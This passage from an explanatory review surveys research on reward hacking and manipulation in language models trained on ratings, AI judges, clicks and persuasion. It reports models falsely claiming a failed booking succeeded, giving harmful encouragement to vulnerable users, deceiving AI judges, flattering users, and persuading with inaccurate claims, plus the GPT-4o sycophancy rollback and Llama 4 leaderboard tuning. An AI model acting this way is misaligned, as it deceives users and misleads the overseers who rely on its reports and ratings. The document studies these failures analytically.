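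These counts are less reliable than the figures for false yeses. An AI judge did the counting, and human labelers given the same kinds of answer agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. The AI judge matched the labelers' majority view 70% to 90% of the time. People may disagree about where enthusiasm ends and empty rhetoric begins, but whether the product had the feature is a matter of fact.

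Instructions can also increase misleading speech. When the researchers told several commercial and open models to serve both a user and a company with conflicting interests, all four kinds generally became more common without any further training.

A shopper who bought the product would soon discover that the feature was missing, but the training used the shopper's satisfaction from before this discovery. Liang and colleagues suggest simulating the outcome first and then asking for feedback.

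### Users who reward bad advice

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, and the model has no information about the raters, whereas a user who clicks a thumbs-up button has often told the model a good deal about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), showed how a model could learn to use this information. Carroll later co-wrote the critique of Wen's experiment.

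Williams's team trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one of the four kinds of conversation, users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. In the others, they asked for help booking a ticket, advice on whether to try something harmful, or opinions on politics.

The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it began to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political views. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.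 Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behavior.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. So for the conversations about personal problems, the team made only some users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and had the rest reward good advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice.

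The formula for the best possible model sets the probability of each answer separately for each prompt, which includes whatever users have revealed about themselves. The formula doesn't include the share of users who are vulnerable, which is why so few were enough. A real model needs enough training examples from such users to distinguish them from others, so their share affects how quickly the model learns the harmful behaviour, but good ratings from the other 98% don't cancel it out.

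This makes average ratings a poor safeguard. Tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change after training, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the data, improved scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. The team also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped claiming success and instead steered users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

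Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. They nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when the researchers had made this very hard to argue. Reading this reasoning would therefore not have been a reliable way to discover the problem.

No real users took part, because repeatedly offering people such advice would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Instead, the researchers decided how vulnerable users would respond, then showed that training could exploit those responses. The experiment is good evidence of how the training method uses such ratings, but it provides almost no evidence of how many people would give them. Williams and colleagues cited the experiment by Wen's team as evidence that similar effects occur with real people, so the faults in that experiment weaken their argument too.

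### Newer models and AI judges

A developer who uses an AI judge may end up training a model on the approval of a judge less capable than the model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to convince a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that its solutions were right. The judge never changed, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

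The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level, and training on the judge's approval raised its accuracy to a peak of 72.6%. After that, approval kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. So the model first learned to solve more problems, then learned to get the judge to approve wrong solutions. Without an answer key, a developer would have seen only the rising approval and not known when to stop training. The model began to exploit a weaker judge sooner.

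The researchers then added a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. The same model played both parts, and the critic earned reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for much longer than before. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early attempts, its criticisms grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favored longer ones. The researchers had to limit each criticism to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining complicated mistakes properly.

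A more careful judge isn't necessarily safer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-standard design, using a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained language models to score well with the smaller judges. Judges that gave a score immediately produced the familiar result. The scores they gave rose, but the gold-standard scores eventually fell.

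With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold-standard scores rose as well, but the researchers read the answers and found that the trained models had learned a way to deceive the judges, including the gold standard. The same method worked on GPT-4.1, which had not been used in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a trained model with only 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing test and ranked above several much stronger models.

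Before training, the two kinds of judge had agreed with the gold standard almost equally well, but this agreement on ordinary answers did not predict what would happen once a model was trained to get high ratings from them. A copy test has the same limitation if an advertiser validates it on existing commercials and an agency then writes new ones to score well on it. The experiment also shows that a gold standard is useful only while the model can't exploit it, because the researchers would have reported a great success if they had looked only at the scores.

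Both experiments tested whether models can fool AI judges, not people, so they can't replace a repeat of the human evaluations by Wen's team that uses a newer model and corrects the faults.

### When models learn to convince

Training can make answers more correct only if the judge scores right answers higher than wrong ones and the model has some way to tell which of its possible answers are right. In the story task, the reward model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, and the answering model usually couldn't either, so almost the only way to earn more reward was to argue better. When both models could read the story, training made the answers more accurate.

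The shop experiment shows that informing the model isn't enough to make it truthful. The assistant had information about which products lacked the feature, but the shoppers didn't, and they preferred to be told that a product had it. If a judge can't tell which answer is right and has no preference among them, training doesn't particularly push a well-informed model toward a wrong one. But the model will learn to give whichever answer the judge prefers, whether or not it is true. When the model lacks the right answer too, it can still raise its reward by sounding sure.

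A developer can test for this before training by giving raters the information and time they will have during training and counting how often they recognise a wrong answer. The evaluators in the story task would have failed this test, since they were wrong more than 40% of the time even about the untrained model's answers. The judge in the mathematics experiment could tell right from wrong fairly well at the start but got worse at it as the model's answers changed, so the developer would have to repeat the test on new answers throughout training.

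## Experiments that train models on clicks, sales and persuasion

The previous experiments trained models on what people or AI judges said about an answer. A developer can instead reward a model for what people do after reading its text, such as clicking on an advertisement, buying something or changing their minds. The developer then doesn't have to rely on ratings, which predict these effects poorly. But a text with little merit can have a large effect, and rewarding effects alone doesn't reward a model for being truthful.

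### A model trained on clicks

Meta, the owner of Facebook, offers advertisers a tool that suggests new wordings for an advertisement they have written. They can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of each advertisement. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, learned to imitate rewritten advertisements. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a new model they trained on clicks.

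Many advertisers had already tried several human-written texts for the same advertisement without changing the image, title or target audience. The researchers paired these texts and marked the one in each pair with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times people saw the advertisement) as preferred. This gave about 7 million pairs, with at least 2,000 views of each text. They then fitted a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in ordinary preference training, but used the behaviour of thousands of Facebook users instead of one rater's opinion.

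The reward model picked the text with more clicks in about 57% of new pairs, almost the same as the 58% O'Keefe found for ratings and changes of mind. In both cases, chance variation in the results makes the predictions look less accurate than they are. At a click-through rate of 3%, a text with 2,000 views gets 60 clicks, give or take about 8. If the true rates of different texts have a standard deviation of 10% of the average (a number invented for this example), a judge who always picks the text with the higher true rate would pick the one with more clicks only about 71% of the time.

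The two texts in a pair may also have reached somewhat different people, because Meta's system automatically tests the texts and favours the ones that do well. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks to the text, which is justified only if the audiences were similar.

In the last step, the researchers trained the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\text{length}(y)]$$

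where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the new text and $r$ the reward model's score. The second term is the usual penalty on drift. The third is a penalty on length, which they added because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

Even so, after a certain amount of training the score kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. Although the model had learned from real behaviour, the researchers still used a small set of human ratings, along with a second reward model trained on different data, to choose which version to keep.

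Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 US advertisers for ten weeks, from February to April 2024. It randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest an improved version of the imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain could be very small or about twice the estimate.

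Meta assigned the models at random, so this is good evidence that giving advertisers AdLlama caused more clicks. It is weaker evidence that a typical AdLlama text attracts more clicks than a typical text from the older model. Advertisers with AdLlama also ran 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, though they did not create more advertisements. Meta's system favours the versions that do best, so some of the gain may come from having more versions to choose from.

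### What the clicks leave out

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that clicks stand in for purchases, which are what advertisers usually want. They used clicks because purchases are rare, which makes the purchase rate much noisier. The main outcomes of the ten-week test were clicks, views, and the numbers of advertisements and versions. The researchers call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but that depends on whether the extra clicks are about as likely as the others to lead to a sale. People who click because of an exciting promise may leave when they see the product.

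The training objective has no term for accuracy either. The paper's discussion of limitations mentions creativity, tone and whether advertisers would choose the text, but not whether its claims are true. Suppose that advertisements offering free delivery get more clicks. The texts in the training pairs came from advertisers, who mostly knew whether they offered free delivery. A reward model could correctly learn that the offer attracts clicks, and a language model could then add the offer to an advertisement for a shop that charges for delivery. The shop could notice the mistake, because an advertiser has to select each text before it runs. But the researchers also suggest using the method for vaccination campaigns and teaching materials, where the person approving a text may not spot a mistake so easily.

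Other companies have had trouble learning from clicks. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, trained a model to write product titles for Alibaba's shopping sites, with click-through rate as the only objective. Their first version, trained on 50,000 pairs, beat the human-written titles only 42.1% of the time. Part of the problem was that many products had few views. A model trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better title in 52.3% of test pairs, compared with 57.6% for one trained on products with more than 500 views.

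To find the reliable pairs, the team ran each comparison twice, on two groups of users under identical conditions. They halved a pair's weight if the machine-written title did not win both times, and gave more weight to larger differences in clicks. The final system raised clicks by 1.11% over the human-written titles. Meta's 6.7% isn't comparable because it was a gain over another AI model. Running the comparison twice makes the click data more reliable, but it doesn't make clicks a better measure of whether a title describes the product correctly.

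### Adding conversions and written rules

Two systems from the Chinese search company Baidu combine a reward for effects with explicit rules about quality. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for predicted conversions, the estimated share of views that lead to a click and then to a purchase or some other action the advertiser wants. They also rewarded variety, correct length and format, and what they call semantic quality (correctness, relevance and avoiding risky claims). They added the rewards one at a time to see what each did. The table shows the results after 150 training steps.

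| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversions | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| The above and predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| The above and variety | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| The above and semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| The same rewards, with some penalties aimed at individual words | 0.203% | 0.939 |

Adding the reward for conversions more than tripled predicted conversions and cut semantic quality by a quarter. The first two versions differed only in this reward, so it is the likely cause, though some of the lost quality may have been relevance rather than truth. Adding a second reward, for semantic quality, raised that quality above its original level, but predicted conversions fell to less than half their peak.

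The lost conversions were only predicted, however. The predictor had learned from existing advertisements, and the second version may have found wordings that the predictor overrated, as language models do with other reward models. The researchers report that the complete system, which included the rules, produced 9.19% more actual conversions than Baidu's older model in a live test. Measuring how many sales the rules prevented would require a live test of the version without rules about correctness, which a search company has good reasons not to run.

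The second system, in use since late May 2026, writes the longer descriptions under search advertisements. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a draft, which two AI judges then check. One checks whether the description contains useful knowledge about what the user searched for, and the other checks whether everything it says about the product appears on the advertiser's web page. The model revises the draft using the judges' explanations of what is wrong. In one example, a draft for a piano shop promised free shipping, which the shop's page did not mention. The judge flagged the claim, and the next draft left it out.

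The reward adds one point for useful knowledge, two points for consistency with the page, and five times the predicted probability of a click. If the judge notices an unsupported claim, the description loses two points, and its predicted probability of a click would have to rise by 40 percentage points to offset the loss. The average predicted probability is about 12%, so inventing an offer almost never increases the reward.

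| Text | Consistent with the advertiser's page | Predicted click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with the same rewards to write a single draft | 72.6% | 12.3% |
| Revising model, next-to-last draft | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Revising model, final draft | 87.2% | 12.4% |

The last revision made the descriptions more faithful and very slightly less clickable. Wei and colleagues say they intended this, because early drafts may contain attractive but unsupported claims. The final descriptions were still much more faithful than the single-draft model's, with no drop in predicted clicks. The true improvement may be smaller, since it was measured by a different AI model using the same instructions that the judge had used in training. In a live test, Baidu's advertising revenue rose by 0.74%, and the share of descriptions that human evaluators gave the top grade rose by 7 percentage points.

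Matching the advertiser's page also doesn't guarantee that a description is true. One search in the paper asks whether black sesame can turn white hair black, and a description could match a sesame seller's page perfectly and still give the wrong answer. Baidu's separate filter for unsupported medical and financial claims removes 4.3% of the health descriptions each day.

### Selecting replies that change minds

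Researchers can easily record clicks and purchases, but they need a survey to measure a change of mind. The largest study of this kind, published in 2025, is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed politics by text with one of 19 language models. The models argued for positions on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims that the models made. Its accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

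To make the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much people's beliefs would change. At each turn of a new conversation, they used it to pick the best of at least 12 replies (best-of-$n$ selection), which leaves the language model itself unchanged. This selection is mild, since picking the best of 12 replies causes a drift of about 1.6 nats per reply, compared with 10 in the largest test by Gao and colleagues.

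O'Keefe's criticism of rating studies suggests that the reward model could have learned to recognise people who are easy to persuade instead of replies that persuade. The researchers dealt with this by randomly assigning people to models with and without the selection, which directly measures the effect of selection.

For two open models from Meta's Llama family, selection raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Selection also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Because assignment was random, these differences are evidence that choosing replies for their effect caused both the gain in persuasion and the small loss of accuracy. With commercial models, selection added only about 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8, perhaps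 because their replies to the same message were too similar.

By contrast, training the open models to imitate 9,000 highly persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.89 percentage points and did not significantly change their persuasiveness. So the effect on accuracy depends on how a developer uses data on persuasion, and the method that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

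A simple instruction reduced accuracy even more. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of several persuasion strategies, including storytelling, appealing to the listener's moral values, and providing facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts was the most persuasive, with an effect 27% larger than simply telling the models to be as persuasive as possible. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed it, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The model made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and apparently didn't have enough accurate ones to use.

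That version of GPT-4o was also 3.50 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI changed the model's training between the two versions without publishing the details, so the comparison doesn't show why they differed and is not evidence that OpenAI trained the model to persuade.

### Simulated customers and voters

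El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for an audience's choices. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news stories. The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, who chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like. The paper's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou trained two open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the texts that most characters had chosen. The table below covers a second version of the training, in which the models also learned to predict the characters' comments.

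In the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. The two figures in each pair come from different trained models. The table shows each model's gain beside the change in that same model's behaviour. The gain is how far the trained model's share of choices exceeded 50% when it competed with its untrained version.

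| Task and model | Gain in share of choices | Texts with the problem, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |

For sales, the problem was misrepresenting the product. For elections and social media, El and Zou call it disinformation, but they tested only whether a text contained figures that were missing from its source, so a candidate's statement could fail by adding a correct statistic. The problems became more common in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay faithful to their sources. The paper's best-known number, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is in the last row,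 but the other model became more accurate on the same task.

When El and Zou described the audience by age, sex, education and income instead of by biography, sales misrepresentation and populist language still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average. The results depend a good deal on how the researchers simulate the audience.

It is also unclear whether pleasing the audience caused the problems. Training barely improved the Qwen model's sales, but its misrepresentation rate rose by about 40%. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so any side effect of training a model on its own writing would look like an effect of competition. A third model, trained on randomly chosen pitches, would separate the two effects.

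The researchers tested one trained model with people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), participants said its product description would make them more likely to buy than the untrained model's would. This suggests that the simulated customers' tastes partly match those of real customers. But nobody bought anything, so the test measured rated appeal, as old opinion-ratings tests did. The result is also less certain than the paper's calculation implies, because the calculation treats all 925 answers as independent, although they came from only 38 people judging 49 products.

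### How persuasive current models are

Commercial models can now persuade people better than experts do without special training, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The researchers told recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to argue using facts and evidence. The models' human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

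The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, the models raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, so their advantage applies to behaviour as well as opinions.

Much of the models' advantage over the debaters came from writing more text in less time. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions practising against it. This is causal evidence that speed and length matter, but it does not show which matters more, or whether the models persuaded people with facts or simply with more text.

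All these conversations were in writing, which suits a language model better than a canvasser who usually talks to people. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and the typical political conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues warned that people may not be willing to have such long and demanding discussions in ordinary life. They also found that a single 200-word message from GPT-4o had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, and that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later. These effects are still large compared with the one or two points that a typical campaign advertisement adds, but they were measured in people who stayed to read the arguments.

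### Whether false claims help

Training a model to persuade could make it less truthful for two reasons. False claims might persuade people better than true ones, or they might be a side effect of something else that persuades, such as making more claims. In both cases, less accurate texts are more persuasive on average, so the training makes the model less accurate. But if the false claims are only a side effect, a developer can remove them without making the texts less persuasive.

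For political persuasion, the evidence favours the view that inaccuracy is a side effect of making models more persuasive, rather than a cause of persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims than a model told to use facts but was, if anything, slightly less persuasive (a difference of −0.73 points, p = 0.157). The test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the study's conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The researchers also found that each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Both findings are only correlations.

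The number of false claims can grow quickly even if nobody wants them. The researchers estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instruction and training. The persuasive effect would rise from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%, so the number of inaccurate claims per conversation would rise from about one to almost seven.

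Selling is different because the truth about a product is often the reason not to buy it. The assistant in the simulated shop earned higher satisfaction by saying that a product had a feature it lacked, and a promise of free shipping attracts customers whether or not the shop offers it. Because the false claim itself appeals to customers, a rule against it will sometimes lose a sale. The Baidu systems suggest that the loss can be small when a model has other ways to improve its text, but they could enforce the rule only because they could check each claim against the advertiser's page.

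## What happened in released systems

ChatGPT answers questions about almost anything, including people's marriages and health, and most of its answers can't be checked against an advertiser's web page. In April 2025 its developer, OpenAI, released an update and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI then published two accounts of what had gone wrong, which describe in unusual detail how it trains and tests a product used by 500 million people a week.

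### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI updated it by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them in one model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes in this update were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

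The new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran a small A/B test, which gave some users the new model and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before its release, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of these testers explicitly reported it and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the users' reactions and the testers' doubts, and it released the model.

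The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behavior. The model was flattering people, "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. That night, staff changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

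In advertising terms, the update had passed its copy test. The A/B test was better than most copy tests in some ways, because it used real customers, their own questions and a comparison group. But it measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model, and a flattering model could do well on all of these. The test also wasn't an independent check on the training, because thumbs ratings were now part of the reward. The new model would be expected to get better ratings whether it had learned to give better answers or more pleasing ones.

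The expert testers had an easier task than the political consultants who tried to predict voters' reactions, because they could compare the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy. OpenAI says it should have paid more attention to the testers. But it doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell how reliable such warnings are.

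### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

OpenAI knew what it had changed, what its tests had found and what its testers had said, and there is little reason to doubt its report of these facts, since they don't flatter the company. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, gave an "early assessment" that several changes had combined to cause it. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably made the shift larger.

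An example shows how changes that look harmless separately could do this. Suppose the main reward takes 0.5 points off a flattering answer, the thumbs signal adds 0.3, and two other changes add 0.15 each. With any one of these changes, a flattering answer still earns less than a plain one, but with all three it earns 0.1 points more. If 10% of the starting model's answers flatter the user, the earlier formula for the best possible model, at a training pressure of $s = 4$, gives 1.5% flattering answers with the main reward alone, between 3% and 5% with one change added, and 14% with all three. A team that tested each change separately could easily miss the small increases.

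These numbers are invented, and OpenAI published no real ones. To find out how much the thumbs data contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same update without it and compare the two models. Neither account reports such an experiment. The first account describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of OpenAI's training, so it isn't clear how much their role changed in this update. The thumbs data is a plausible cause, because people rate approving answers more highly, but it could have been a minor one.

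### Voting without knowing the model's name

Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, also depends on which answers people like. Its website opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. Because the names are hidden, a famous brand gets no advantage. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers can still fit a model to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

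The site calculates each model's score with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models. A model that is 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, and one that is 10 points ahead should win only about 51%. A small difference in score can therefore move a model several places in the ranking but matter little to its users.

In August 2024 the operators introduced an adjustment for style, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. They added terms to the formula for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text:

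$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\dots+\gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, divided by their total for that feature and then put on a common scale. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Each $\gamma$ is the effect of the corresponding feature on votes, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores after adjusting for these features.

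Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. If the common scale is in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival should win about 56% of the time. This advantage is modest, but some models moved a long way in the ranking.

| Model | Rank before adjustment | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
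|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length and formatting are hard to separate because long answers tend to contain more lists. When the operators left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

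The adjustment can also remove too much, because some answers are longer for a good reason. The operators give the example of working through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes an answer both longer and better. They say randomised experiments would be needed to separate the effect of length from that of quality. The adjustment also doesn't help when voters miss a mistake, since a short, plain and wrong answer can still win.

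It also left out tone. In a later analysis, Arena had a language model classify answers from very negative to very positive, and counted emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask to be insulted for fun. This analysis is observational too, so it can't show that a cheerful tone caused people to prefer an answer.

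Voters respond to more than style. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates that improvements in models' intelligence account for 61% of the average user's welfare gain, and 71% for coding. Surge AI, by contrast, checked 500 of the leaderboard's votes and disagreed with 52%. The company sells human ratings, so it benefits if people distrust free ones. Its figure is also surprisingly high, because someone choosing at random between two answers would disagree with only about half of the votes. Experts in the Search Arena study agreed with users much more often, so Surge's sample or standards were probably unusual.

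### The experimental Llama 4

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a downloadable model. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a leaderboard score of 1417, which was good enough for second place, but the score was for "an experimental chat version". People who tried the downloadable model noticed that it behaved differently from the experimental version.

The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions.

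With the style adjustment, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The downloadable version, which the operators added a few days later, ranked 32nd on 12 April. So length and formatting, as the site measured them, seem to explain only a small part of the gap. Tone may explain some of the rest, since the experimental version also dropped in Arena's later analysis of tone and emojis. The experimental version may also have given better answers.

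This is good evidence that a developer can greatly improve a model's ranking by tuning it to please voters. It doesn't show that the tuning made the model less accurate, because the tests of ability used the downloadable version. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks that version 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time of release, so it was a fairly capable model that voters didn't particularly like. Researchers would have to give both versions the same accuracy tests to learn how the tuning affected accuracy.

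Meta didn't publish what it had changed, and OpenAI had changed several things at once. The two cases show that a developer can release or promote a model that people like for the wrong reasons, but not how often ratings alone cause this. Both cases became public because something looked wrong, and nobody outside the companies knows how many other models they trained on similar ratings without trouble.

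### Choosing among private versions

Three weeks after the Llama 4 release, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader criticism of the leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some developers had tested many unnamed versions of a model on the site and published only the best score. They identified 27 such versions that Meta had tested in the run-up to Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

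Choosing the best of many scores favours lucky ones. To demonstrate this, the team entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

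The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the benefit. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while its main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Arena's figure is reasonable if the versions are equally good, because a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

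But developers don't test identical models. Suppose voters like some of the 27 versions more than others, with a standard deviation of 20 points (a number invented for this example). The highest-scoring version would be about 42 points above the average. About 38 of those points would reflect voters' preferences, and 4 would be luck. Two different versions of another Cohere model scored 38 points apart, with nine models ranked between them.

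Arena is right that new votes soon remove the effect of luck, but it doesn't follow, as Arena argues, that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, because the votes only measure which version people prefer. Picking the favourite of 27 versions is the same procedure as picking the best-rated of many texts, and it can raise appeal much more than quality.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. To test how much the data helped, they trained a small model on three mixtures of examples. As the site's share of the mixture rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a version of Llama 3.1 rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on 500 questions taken from the site. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

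Arena replied that an AI judge, not voters, had decided those wins. The questions are known to rank models much as the leaderboard does, but this may no longer hold once a developer trains a model for them. The nearly unchanged MMLU score doesn't prove that the gains were superficial, since a model can learn to explain things better without learning new facts. The experiment does show that training on the site's questions helps with similar ones, and some of the site's questions return almost unchanged. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

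### The position in late 2026

The leaderboard's rules now deal with some of these problems. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, says that if developers show a model on the site before its release, they must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If a model took part in private tests, its score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The first rule would have caught the Llama 4 entry, and the second reduces the benefit of luck. But developers may still test several private versions and release the one voters like most.

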